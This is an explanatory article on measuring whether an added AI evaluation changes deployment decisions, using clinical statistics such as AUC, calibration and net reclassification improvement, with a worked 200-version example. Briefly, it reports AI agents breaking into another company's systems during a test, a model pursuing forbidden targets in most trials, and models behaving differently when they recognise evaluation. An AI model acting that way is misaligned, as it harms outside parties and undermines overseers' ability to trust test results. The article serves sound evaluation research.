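# Judging whether an added AI evaluation changes deployment decisions

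## What is an added evaluation supposed to change?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes several kinds in its introduction to safety evaluations. In a benchmark, testers grade a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, people try to break through its safeguards. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. All of these measure proxies for real-world outcomes. For example, testers might assess whether a chatbot would help with a biological attack by checking whether its laboratory protocols are technically sound or whether it shortens the planning.

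Developers of the most capable systems run a set of evaluations, called a pre-deployment battery, before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results in seven areas, including cyberattack skills, safety when the model acts as an agent, and alignment (broadly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends).

A developer tests a system to decide what to do with it. When someone proposes adding a test, the battery without it is the baseline battery, and the battery with it is the expanded battery. Comparing their overall accuracy doesn't show whether the new test changes the developer's decisions, because an added test can change some decisions while barely affecting the accuracy score, or raise the score without changing any decisions.

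### From test results to a decision

A deployment decision is a developer's choice to release a system, hold it back, or restrict its release. A restricted release gives the system to only some users, or gives it to most users with some of its abilities blocked. A developer can make different decisions for systems with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It released Fable 5.1 for general use with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and gives direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations.

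To get from test results to an action, a developer also needs a stated decision rule. In established risk management, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an organisation sets its criteria first and then compares the assessed risk with them. It reduces and reassesses any risk that is too high, and the release can go ahead once the risk is acceptable. The leading AI companies mostly apply such criteria to capabilities, by naming a dangerous ability and checking whether the model has it. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The South Korean company Naver has risk tiers that match the possible decisions almost one for one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Naver deploys and monitors low-risk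 systems, does not deploy high-risk ones, and for those in between either limits access to authorised users or waits for further safety measures.

A rule can also be purely arithmetical. *Open Problems* reports no rule this exact from the large developers, but *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) combines several measures of a model's security, privacy and calibration into one score. A score of 80 or more means "production", a score from 65 up to 80 means "conditional", and anything lower means "not recommended". Anyone can then work out the effect of a change in score. Three more points would move a model at 78 from "conditional" to "production" but leave a model at 70 in "conditional".

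Most developers of frontier systems leave more to judgement. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On another test, in which a model must design DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one pathogen out of ten, well short of the level that Anthropic had labelled "low concern". Anthropic weighed these results alongside its other evidence, without letting any single score decide the matter, and concluded that the model may have crossed the threshold for giving significant help with known biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in other industries. This makes it harder to show what an additional test has changed, since there may be no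 record of what the developer would have decided without it.

### Two hundred versions of a system

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 200 versions of a system. Of these, 40 are unacceptable, meaning that each would cause the harm in question if released, and the other 160 are acceptable. The developer runs the baseline battery on every version and uses the results to calculate an estimated risk, the probability that the version is unacceptable. The developer holds a version if its estimated risk is at or above the decision threshold of 25% and releases it otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example excludes restricted release and assumes we know which versions are unacceptable, though in practice we hardly ever would.

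| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable versions | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Acceptable versions | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of unacceptable versions that the developer holds, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of acceptable versions that the developer releases, here 128 of 160, or 80%. The remaining cells count the mistakes, which are 16 wrongful releases and 32 wrongful holds.

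Both percentages depend on the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the developer would hold all 200 versions, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. With a threshold above the highest estimated risk, it would hold none, and the two figures would swap. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the share of acceptable versions wrongly held on the horizontal axis, for every possible threshold. The 25% threshold is the point on that curve where the wrongly held share is 20% and sensitivity is 60%.

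The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole curve in one number. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) explains it for patients as the chance that a person with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a person without it. The baseline battery has an AUC of 0.78, so the unacceptable version has the higher estimated risk in about 4,990 of the 40 × 160 = 6,400 possible pairs of an unacceptable and an acceptable version. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Statisticians call this ranking ability discrimination. The AUC is easy to confuse with the share of correct decisions, but unlike that share, it doesn't depend on the threshold. In the example the two happen to be close, with 152 of 200 decisions, or 76%, correct.

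A battery can rank versions well and still get their actual risks badly wrong. Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. Of the 56 versions that the developer holds, 24 (43%) are unacceptable, as are 16 (11%) of the 144 that it releases. If the battery is well calibrated, its estimated risks should average about 43% in the held group and about 11% in the released group. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of poor calibration in a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing each of the model's estimates by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would no longer qualify for advanced surgery. Dividing the estimates for the 200 versions by 100 would likewise leave the AUC at 0.78, but no estimated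 risk would exceed 1%, so the developer would release every version.

### A question from cardiology

Researchers in heart medicine have judged new tests by their effect on the AUC, and some became dissatisfied with that practice. Doctors had long used age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes to estimate a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease and decide whom to treat. By the 2000s researchers were proposing many new blood markers. Wang, Gona and colleagues (2006), in *Multiple biomarkers for the prediction of first major cardiovascular events and death*, studied ten of them and found that they added only small gains to the standard risk factors. Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, cite figures from that work in which the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.77. Some scientists concluded that medicine would have to wait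 for better markers, while others began to doubt that the AUC was the right way to judge them.

Cook, one of the doubters, noted that HDL cholesterol, which doctors already used as a risk factor, raised the AUC only from 0.77 to 0.78 in data on almost 27,000 women. Requiring a clear rise in AUC from each new marker would have ruled out most of the established ones too. Cook advised looking at how many patients a marker moves into a different risk category and whether the new category is more accurate. For an expensive or invasive marker, Cook also advised asking whether the result would change the patient's treatment. Pencina and colleagues turned the counting of moves between risk categories into an index, the net reclassification improvement.

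Two decades later, cardiologists often still leave the question unanswered. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a 2026 systematic review, covers markers measured in patients who have had a narrowed heart artery opened. Very few of the studies it reviewed reported any gain in discrimination, check on calibration, or effect on classification or decisions, and none reported all of these.

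Medical treatment decisions are similar enough to AI deployment decisions that the same tools can be used. A system version corresponds to the patient, being unacceptable corresponds to having the disease, and holding the version corresponds to treatment. The 25% threshold for the 200 versions corresponds to the risk at which a doctor would start treatment. In a later overview, *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (2018), Cook cites a risk of 7.5% as a suggested starting point for prescribing statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs.

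The parallel with medical testing breaks down because developers build and alter AI systems in response to tests, whereas a new assay does not change a patient's arteries. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an example. After AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI trained its next model, Astra, to respect security restrictions more reliably and built a new test around the incident. On that test, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none. Astra also scored 100% on an existing benchmark for writing software exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, a problem known as contamination, so it assembled a new set of 20 more recent vulnerabilities.

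A sensitivity of 60%, measured on past versions of an AI system, is a weaker guide to future versions than the same figure would be for a blood test. Sensitivity varies in medicine too, and Cook points out that a test tends to be more sensitive in severe cases than in mild ones. But AI systems, unlike patients, may also change because developers train them to pass the test. CSET describes how "teaching to the test" can produce high scores at the expense of other aims. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and may then behave differently than they would in use.

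### Accurate, consequential, beneficial

Someone who argues for an added evaluation may be claiming that it is accurate, that it changes decisions, or that it improves them. These claims need different evidence, but people often show that an evaluation is accurate and then conclude that it will improve decisions. Van Calster and colleagues object to this inference. They argue that good discrimination and calibration cannot show that doctors should use a model, because neither accounts for how much harm different mistakes do.

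An accurate evaluation can easily leave deployment decisions unchanged. Suppose a new test makes a developer's risk estimates more accurate, raising one version's from 40% to 60% and lowering another's from 10% to 5%. The developer still holds back the first version and releases the second, as it would have without the test. Anthropic already reasons this way when it tests models that do not push the frontier. It may skip laborious work such as uplift trials because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

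The number of decisions an added evaluation changes doesn't show whether it improved them, since even a random test would change some. Suppose the expanded battery leads a developer to hold 20 versions that it would otherwise have released, out of a group of 144 in which 16 are unacceptable. At best, the developer has caught all 16 and wrongly held 4 acceptable versions. At worst, it has caught none and wrongly held 20. If the new test were pure noise and picked the 20 at random, the developer could expect to catch about 2 unacceptable versions and wrongly hold about 18 acceptable ones.

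Pencina and colleagues give a medical example in which the error is harder to notice. A new marker moves 100 people from a category with a 10–20% risk of disease into the category above 20%, and 25 of them develop the disease. The move improves the classification of only those 25 people, since the other 75 should have stayed where they were. It can still look like a success because the observed rate of 25% fits the new category.

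Showing that decisions have improved therefore requires knowing which of the versions whose decisions changed were unacceptable, and comparing the two kinds of mistake. Most added evaluations would presumably fall between the best case and the worst, preventing some wrongful releases but causing some new wrongful holds. Whether that is a gain depends on how many wrongful holds the developer would accept to prevent one wrongful release. The developer's choice of a 25% threshold already implies an answer, which a measure called net benefit makes explicit.

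## Why can an accuracy score barely move while decisions change?

The blood markers that disappointed cardiologists raised the AUC by about 0.01. A test that raises the AUC that little can still change decisions. The AUC averages a battery's performance over every possible decision threshold, while a developer uses only one, so a sizeable effect at that threshold may barely change the average. The AUC also gets harder to raise as the baseline battery improves, so a test that would add a lot to a poor battery's AUC may add very little to a good one's.

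### One threshold among many

Pencina and colleagues write the AUC as a weighted average of sensitivity:

AUC = ∫ S(u) f(u) du

Here S(u) is the sensitivity at threshold u, and f(u) is the density of estimated risks among the acceptable systems. Each range of thresholds gets a weight equal to the share of acceptable systems whose estimated risks fall within it. In the running example, 128 of the 160 acceptable versions have estimated risks below the developer's threshold of 25%, so thresholds below 25% get 80% of the weight.

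Suppose 40 of the 200 versions have an estimated risk of exactly 25%, so the developer holds them all. Ten are unacceptable and 30 are acceptable. A new test splits them into 20 versions with an estimated risk of 30%, of which 6 are unacceptable, and 20 with an estimated risk of 20%, of which 4 are unacceptable. The developer now releases the second group, which changes a tenth of all its decisions. It releases 16 acceptable versions that it would have held, but also 4 unacceptable ones.

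The AUC barely changes. The 40 versions form 10 × 30 = 300 of the 6,400 pairs used to calculate it. When their estimated risks were identical, each pair counted as half right, for a total of 150. After the split, 96 pairs are in the right order and 148 are still tied, so the total is 96 + 74 = 170. If no other version has an estimated risk between 20% and 30%, the AUC rises by 20/6,400, or about 0.003.

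The same gain in AUC can leave every decision unchanged. Suppose the new test works instead on 40 versions with an estimated risk of 10%, 4 of them unacceptable. It splits them into 20 versions at 15%, with 3 unacceptable, and 20 at 5%, with 1 unacceptable. If no other version lies between those two figures, the total again rises by 20 pairs and the AUC by 0.003. But all 40 versions are still well below 25%, so the developer releases them all, as it would have without the test. Cook points out that, for patients, distinguishing a risk of 1.0% from one of 1.1% counts as much towards the AUC as distinguishing 5% from 20%, if the two pairs are equally far apart in rank.

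A study of heart disease risk gives a real example of this averaging. Pencina and colleagues added HDL cholesterol to a risk model for 3,264 people, 183 of whom developed the disease within ten years. The AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.774. Treatment guidelines used two risk thresholds, 6% and 20%. Sensitivity rose from 70.5% to 76.5% at the first and from 13.1% to 19.1% at the second, so the new model identified 11 more of the 183 people at each threshold. Specificity barely changed.

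*Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models* (Wu and Lee, 2014) uses a simulation to compare two markers. The first was equally informative for everybody, while the second was informative mainly in the "grey zone", where the baseline model's estimate is close to the average risk and so is little help to a doctor. The first marker raised the AUC from 0.822 to 0.841, and the second raised it from 0.822 to 0.844. Although the AUCs were almost the same, the second marker moved far more people out of the grey zone. For a developer, such a marker would matter most if the decision threshold lay in that zone.

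Van Calster and colleagues advise against computing the area under only the relevant part of the curve as a fix. People usually choose that part by setting a minimum sensitivity, such as 90%, but the same minimum can correspond to very different decision thresholds, depending on the specificity and how common the disease is.

### Why a better battery is harder to improve

Suppose that the risk scores of acceptable systems follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of unacceptable systems follow the same curve shifted upwards by a distance δ. Pick one system at random from each group. The difference between their scores is also normal, with a mean of δ and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The unacceptable system has the higher score whenever this difference is above zero, so

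AUC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. An AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a δ of 1.09.

The baseline separates the two groups by a distance δ₁, and an added test separates them by a distance δ₂. If the new results are independent of the baseline scores within each group, the best combined score weights each part by its own distance. The gap between the group means and the variance within each group are then both δ₁² + δ₂². Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a combined distance of √(δ₁² + δ₂²), so the added test barely increases the distance when δ₂ is much smaller than δ₁.

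The table adds a test with δ₂ = 0.5 to four baseline batteries.

| Baseline AUC | Baseline distance | Combined distance | Expanded AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.78 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 1.88 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The test carries the same information in every row, but its apparent value depends on what the developer already had and on the order in which the developer adopted its tests. With four independent tests of this strength, the first raises the AUC from 0.50 to 0.64 and the fourth raises it from 0.73 to 0.76. Someone who judged each test by how much it raised the AUC when it was added would rate the first more than four times as highly as the fourth, though they are equally good. Real evaluations usually overlap, which tends to shrink the later gains further.

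The pattern also holds without bell curves. In *Small improvement in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Martens, Tonk and colleagues (2016) simulated 100,000 people and added a single yes-or-no risk factor to models of varying quality. They measured the factor's strength by its odds ratio, which is the odds of having the factor among people who get the disease divided by the odds among people who don't. Raising the AUC by 0.03 required an odds ratio of 1.7 when the baseline AUC was 0.61, and 5.0 when it was 0.90.

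### How strong a marker has to be

Epidemiologists have traditionally regarded an odds ratio of 3 as a strong association. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance*, showed that a yes-or-no marker with this odds ratio sorts individuals poorly. If it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, it finds only 25% of the sick. To find 80% of the sick, it would have to flag almost 60% of the healthy.

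For a marker measured on a continuous scale, Pepe and colleagues give the odds ratio for a rise of two standard deviations. Under the normal model this equals e^(2δ), so an odds ratio of 3 means a distance δ of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.65. They found classification very inaccurate unless the odds ratio was at least 16, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.84. At an odds ratio of 16, a threshold that flags 10% of healthy people still misses more than 40% of the sick. The test in the table has an odds ratio of about 2.7, so by this standard it classifies poorly even though it is a respectable risk factor.

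They also give the example of CA-125, a blood marker that is clearly associated with pancreatic cancer even after accounting for another marker, CA-19-9. But if doctors accept false alarms in 5% of healthy people, CA-19-9 alone detects 68% of the cancers, and adding CA-125 raises this to 71%.

Cook accepts this arithmetic but points out that weak factors can add up to a useful model. In the widely used Framingham model of heart disease risk, no factor except age multiplies the rate of disease by more than 2.2, yet the factors together give an AUC of 0.74 in men and 0.77 in women. Cook also argues that a marker's importance depends on the patient's initial risk. A marker that triples the risk does not change the recommended treatment for a patient who goes from 1% to 3%, but it does for one who goes from 8% to 24%.

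### Is the AUC insensitive?

Other statisticians think critics blame the AUC for the weakness of the markers. Janssens and Martens (2020), in *Revisiting the area under the ROC Curve*, point out that the ROC curve is another way to draw the distributions of estimated risk for people with and without the disease. If adding a marker doesn't move the curve, it hasn't separated the distributions any further. The one exception they accept is that the AUC can miss a rare risk factor with a strong effect.

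The 2016 simulation supports them up to a point. It tracked both the AUC and the gap between the average estimated risk of people who got the disease and that of people who didn't. When the AUC rose by only 0.01, the gap generally widened very little, unless the baseline AUC was above 0.90. Among 33 published genetic studies, whenever the AUC rose by less than 0.01, the gap widened by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that a small gain in AUC usually means a small gain overall. It can't show what happens at a particular threshold, because the change in the gap is an average over all thresholds, as Pencina and colleagues prove.

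Martens and colleagues go further and say that when the AUC doesn't improve, the old and new ROC curves coincide. That is true if the gain is exactly zero and both sets of risk estimates are correct, because extra information then can't lower the curve anywhere. With a gain of 0.003, the curves differ, and the whole difference may lie around the threshold in use, as it did for the 40 versions at 25%.

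Their view is stronger as a warning against counting changed decisions. Normally distributed scores with δ = 1.09 closely reproduce the running example, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 79% at the 25% threshold. Adding the test with δ₂ = 0.5 raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 and changes about 21 of the 200 decisions. About 12 of those changes correct a mistake and about 9 make a new one, a net gain of about 3 correct decisions. Stern (2022), in *Why Risk Factors Minimally Change the ROC Curve AUC*, describes the same pattern in heart patients. A new risk factor raises the estimated risk of some patients in each risk group and lowers it for others, but patients from neighbouring groups largely replace those who leave. Many patients' estimates change, while the overall spread of risks barely widens.

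A small gain in AUC often correctly indicates that the added marker is weak. In *Longitudinal trajectory characteristics of the erythropoietin resistance index*, adding an index of how poorly dialysis patients respond to an anaemia drug raised the AUC for predicting death from 0.751 to 0.753. The researchers then checked how the addition would affect decisions across a range of thresholds and found hardly any benefit at most of them.

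Statistical significance doesn't show whether an improvement in prediction is worth having either. HDL cholesterol was a highly significant predictor in Pencina and colleagues' data, yet it didn't raise the AUC significantly. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, report that this conflict is common when researchers test first the marker and then the AUC. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues proved that the two tests address the same hypothesis, because a marker that adds any information about risk must improve prediction to some degree. *How to interpret a small increase in AUC* (2014) argues that statistics alone can't determine whether the improvement is worthwhile, and that one must also consider the costs and benefits of the decision.

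### Benchmark averages and leaderboards

Like the AUC, an average benchmark score ignores decision thresholds, although it describes one AI system rather than how well a battery ranks many. Anthropic's mark for notable capability on its long virology tasks is 0.80. If a developer averages ten such tasks with equal weight, a model that improves from 0.78 to 0.82 on one task crosses the mark, but its average rises by only 0.004. An improvement from 0.30 to 0.70 on one task would raise the average by 0.04, ten times as much, without crossing the mark.

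A low score on a new benchmark can likewise have little effect on an average. A model that averages 90% on ten benchmarks and scores 40% on an eleventh still averages about 85%. If the eleventh measures how reliably the model refuses to help with a biological attack, the 40% score may be reason enough to withhold the model. The average directly affects the decision only when the developer's decision rule uses it, as in the clinical auditing scheme with cut-offs at 65 and 80.

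Leaderboard ranks discard more information than accuracy scores because they record only the order of the models. If every model on a leaderboard gets better at writing software exploits by the same amount, no rank changes, though several models may have passed the level at which their developers would restrict release. Two models can also swap first and second place while both stay far below that level. So whether a new benchmark reshuffles a leaderboard doesn't show whether it would change a release decision.

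## How is a change in decisions measured?

A developer can find which decisions an added evaluation changes by making each decision twice, once from the baseline battery's results and once from the expanded battery's, using the same decision rule and threshold. A reclassification table lists the baseline decisions in rows and the expanded ones in columns. A version moves up if the decision changes from release to hold, and down if it changes from hold to release.

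Suppose the developer of the 200 versions is considering adding evaluation A, which raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.79. A move up is right for an unacceptable version and wrong for an acceptable one, so the table shows the two groups separately.

| Baseline decision | Held with A | Released with A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, held | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Unacceptable, released | 8 | 8 | 16 |
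| Acceptable, held | 22 | 10 | 32 |
| Acceptable, released | 14 | 114 | 128 |

With evaluation A, the developer changes 34 of its 200 decisions, or 17%. Of the unacceptable versions, 8 move up and 2 move down, while 14 acceptable versions move up and 10 move down. Of these changes, 18 correct a mistake and 16 make a new one, so the number of correct decisions rises only from 152 to 154.

Machine-learning researchers count new mistakes in a similar way when a developer updates a language model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. These can occur even when the new model scores better overall. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of questions the old model got right. The equivalent for evaluation A is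 16 out of 152, or 11%. But that figure combines 2 new wrongful releases with 14 new wrongful holds, which a developer is unlikely to consider equally bad.

### The net reclassification improvement

Pencina and colleagues condense the table into an index, the net reclassification improvement:

NRI = [P(up | unacceptable) − P(down | unacceptable)] + [P(down | acceptable) − P(up | acceptable)]

Here P(up | unacceptable) is the share of unacceptable versions that move up, and the other terms are defined the same way. Each bracket is the share of versions that move in the right direction minus the share that move in the wrong direction. For evaluation A, the unacceptable versions contribute 8/40 − 2/40 = +0.15 and the acceptable ones contribute 10/160 − 14/160 = −0.025, so the NRI is 0.125.

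When a developer has only two possible decisions, the two parts are the changes in sensitivity and specificity. The +0.15 is the rise in sensitivity from 60% to 75%, and the −0.025 is the fall in specificity from 80% to 77.5%.

The total is harder to interpret because it adds a share of 40 versions to a share of 160. The net gain is 2 correct decisions in 200, or 1%, but an NRI of 0.125 is easily misread as meaning that 12.5% of decisions improve. The NRI can reach 2 if the baseline battery gets every decision wrong and the expanded one gets every decision right. The developer's baseline makes 16 wrongful releases and 32 wrongful holds, so the most any addition could score is 16/40 + 32/160 = 0.60.

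The relative weight of the two kinds of mistake in the total also depends only on the sizes of the two groups, not on how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful hold. Catching one more unacceptable version adds 1/40 to the NRI, and wrongly holding one more acceptable version subtracts 1/160, so one catch offsets four wrongful holds. With 20 unacceptable versions and 180 acceptable ones, one catch would offset nine.

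The NRI can be zero even when a test changes many decisions. In the earlier example of 40 versions with an estimated risk of exactly 25%, a new test led the developer to release 20 versions that it would otherwise have held, 4 of them unacceptable and 16 acceptable. The two parts of the NRI are −4/40 = −0.10 for unacceptable versions and +16/160 = +0.10 for acceptable ones, so the NRI is zero, the same as for a test that changes no decisions.

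For these reasons Cook recommends always reporting the two parts separately, which also lets readers apply their own weights. Researchers still treat a positive total as a sign of improvement. *New 10-Year Atherosclerosis Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score* (2026), a study of women who served in the US armed forces, does this even though it defines both parts. Someone who judged evaluation A this way would overlook a net increase of four wrongful holds.

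Even the +0.15 could be luck, since it rests on only ten moves. If evaluation A made no difference to sensitivity in the long run, each move would be as likely to go down as up, and ten coin tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Pencina and colleagues used similar logic to build a significance test for the whole index. Cook prefers to express the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the index for each one.

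### Checking the versions that moved

Before the NRI, researchers judged reclassification by checking how many of the people who changed category went on to develop the disease. Cook did this in 2007 for the 26,901 women in the HDL cholesterol data, using risk categories with boundaries at 5%, 10% and 20%. Adding HDL cholesterol to the risk model moved 1,920 women to a different category, only 7% of the total but about 34% of those whose risk had been between 5% and 20%. Of the women who started in the 5–10% category, 593 moved down and 291 moved up. The observed ten-year risk was 3.7% in the group that moved down and 14.7% in the group that moved up, so both risks fell within the new categories. When Cook added a random variable instead, only about 1% of women changed category, and the new category was more accurate for roughly half of them.

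The same check works for evaluation A. Of the 22 versions that move up, 8 (36%) are unacceptable. That is above the 25% threshold, so as a group they belong among the versions the developer holds. Of the 12 that move down, 2 (17%) are unacceptable. That is below the threshold, so as a group they belong among those it releases.

A test that produced only noise would fail this check. Suppose it moved the same number of versions at random, 22 of the 144 that the developer would have released and 12 of the 56 that the developer would have held. About 11% of those moving up and 43% of those moving down would be unacceptable, so both groups would be on the wrong side of the threshold. The expected NRI would be about −0.15.

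The check applies only to each group as a whole, as in Pencina and colleagues' example of 100 reclassified people. Of the 22 versions that evaluation A moves up, 14 are acceptable, and the developer would have been right to release them. The check and the NRI can also disagree because they weigh wrongful releases and wrongful holds differently. In the 25% example, 20% of the 20 released versions are unacceptable, so the group passes the check, but the NRI is zero.

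### HDL cholesterol in the Framingham study

Pencina and colleagues introduced the NRI with data from the Framingham Heart Study, an American study that began in 1948. In 1971 it enrolled 5,124 children of the original participants and the children's spouses. Of these, 3,951 people aged 30 to 74 attended an examination between 1987 and 1992. Pencina and colleagues excluded those who already had cardiovascular disease or lacked data on standard risk factors, which left the 3,264 people mentioned earlier. The outcome was a first coronary event, such as a heart attack or angina, within ten years.

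The researchers built two models of ten-year risk. Both used sex, age, diabetes, smoking, blood pressure and total cholesterol, and one also used HDL cholesterol. They then used each model to sort everyone into three risk categories, divided at the 6% and 20% treatment thresholds, and counted how many people changed category between the models.

| | People | Moved up | Moved down | Contribution to NRI |
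|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a coronary event | 183 | 29 | 7 | +0.120 |
| Had no event | 3,081 | 173 | 174 | +0.000 |

The NRI was 0.121 (p < 0.001), whereas the AUC rose by only 0.012 (p = 0.092). The improvement in NRI came entirely from people who had a coronary event. Among those who didn't, 347 changed category, but almost equal numbers moved up and down.

This is fairly weak evidence about HDL cholesterol itself, and Pencina and colleagues present it mainly to illustrate the method. They built and assessed both models on the same people, which tends to make a new marker look more useful than it is. Cook notes that this effect may be small when researchers add a single marker in a large data set.

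The size of the NRI also depends on the choice of categories. Steyerberg, Vedder and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Incremental Predictive Value of Markers*, reanalysed the same data with a single threshold of 20%, the risk above which guidelines recommended statins. The NRI fell to 0.058, less than half its former value, although the risk estimates were unchanged. The three-category index had included the gain in sensitivity at both thresholds, while the new one included only the gain at 20%. Across this threshold, 45 people moved up, of whom 31% had a coronary event, and 29 moved down, of whom 10% did. Both groups therefore passed the check against the 20% threshold.

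### More than two decisions

A developer that can also choose a restricted release needs a three-by-three table for each group. The NRI formula stays the same, and any move towards hold counts as a move up. Moving an unacceptable version from release to restricted release therefore adds 1/40 to the NRI, as much as moving it from release to hold.

Cook describes a weighted version of the index that counts how many categories each person moves. It usually gives a similar result unless many people move two or more categories. For AI systems, the number of categories moved could be a poor guide to the harm prevented. If a restricted release blocks a version's one dangerous ability, moving the version to that category might prevent nearly all the harm that a hold would. The full table shows how many versions made each kind of move, so a developer can judge each kind separately.

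An NRI with categories measures changes in decisions only if the developer acts differently on either side of each boundary. A researcher could sort the 200 versions into five bands of estimated risk and count every move between them, but if the developer uses a single decision threshold of 25%, most of those moves would not change the decision.

Another variant, the NRI(p), has a single threshold equal to the share of the population that has the disease. Cook credits it with good statistical properties but doubts that it is always clinically relevant. In the HDL cholesterol data on women, the average ten-year risk was about 3%. A threshold at that level would classify about 28% of the women as high risk, but the suggested threshold for starting statins is 7.5%. For the 200 versions, the NRI(p) threshold would be 20%, whereas the developer uses 25%.

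### Measures without a threshold

The category-free NRI uses the same formula but counts any rise in estimated risk as a move up and any fall as a move down. A version whose estimated risk rises from 40% to 41% counts as much as one whose risk rises from 10% to 60%.

Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the category-free NRI depends only on the added test. If the new results are independent of the baseline scores within each group, a result above the midpoint between the two group averages raises a version's estimated risk, and a result below it lowers the estimate. For the test with δ₂ = 0.5, about 60% of unacceptable versions move up and 40% move down, while about 40% of acceptable versions move up and 60% move down. The category-free NRI is therefore about 0.4 whether the baseline AUC is 0.50 or 0.90. This makes it a reasonable measure of how informative the test is on its own, but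 not of how much the test adds to a particular battery. Cook likewise describes it as a measure of association rather than of improvement in the model.

Pencina and colleagues introduced the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) alongside the original NRI. The IDI accounts for the size of each change by measuring how much a new test widens the gap between the average estimated risks of unacceptable and acceptable versions. The 2016 simulation tracked the same gap.

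The IDI is also an average over all thresholds and, unlike the AUC, gives each one equal weight. If the threshold were picked at random between 0% and 100%, the developer would hold a version with an estimated risk of 40% about 40% of the time. The average estimated risk of the unacceptable versions therefore equals the average sensitivity over all thresholds, and the average estimated risk of the acceptable versions equals the average share of them wrongly held. So the IDI is the rise in average sensitivity minus any rise in the average share of acceptable versions wrongly held.

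In the Framingham data, average sensitivity rose from 0.120 to 0.128 and the IDI was 0.009, with a p-value of 0.008. These gains are much smaller than the six-point rise in sensitivity at each treatment threshold because they are averaged over all possible thresholds. Only about 4% of people had an estimated risk above 20%, so adding HDL cholesterol could change little at thresholds above that level, which make up four-fifths of the range. Cook notes that IDI values are typically low and hard to interpret.

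Neither measure distinguishes a test that changes decisions from one that doesn't. For example, the two earlier tests raised the AUC equally, one by splitting 40 versions at 25% and the other by splitting 40 at 10%.

| | Split at 25% | Split at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in AUC | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Category-free NRI | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| IDI | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Decisions changed | 20 | 0 |
| NRI at the 25% threshold | 0 | 0 |
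| Part for unacceptable versions | −0.10 | 0 |
| Part for acceptable versions | +0.10 | 0 |

Only the number of changed decisions and the two separate parts of the NRI differ between these tests. Pencina and colleagues advise using sensitivity, specificity or the NRI when a threshold determines the treatment, and the AUC or the IDI when there is no threshold. They also suggest giving more weight in the IDI to the thresholds that matter most. A developer with a stated decision rule is in the first situation, while one that relies on overall judgement may be closer to the second.

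Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for medical AI and did not list the NRI or the IDI as essential. Their list of essentials consists of the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of estimated risks for each outcome group, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Both the NRI and the IDI are known to sometimes show an improvement when the added marker is useless, often because the risk estimates are poorly calibrated.

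## When does a reclassification index mislead?

An added evaluation that provides no new information should score zero on a measure of improvement, or below zero if its noise makes the risk estimates worse. Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers*, argued that the NRI and the IDI fail this test. On these indices, even a model with exactly the right probabilities can appear to improve without new information.

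### Exaggerated estimates

The blog post *Net Reclassification Index* (2015) describes a simple way to produce a misleading index, starting with a risk score that divides people into a high-risk and a low-risk group, then raising every high-risk estimate and lowering every low-risk one.

Suppose the baseline battery estimates 43% for each of the 56 versions the developer holds back and 11% for each of the 144 it releases, and both estimates match the observed frequencies. The developer then adds a benchmark that duplicates an existing one, but treats their agreement as independent confirmation. The 43% estimates rise to 60%, and the 11% estimates fall to 5%.

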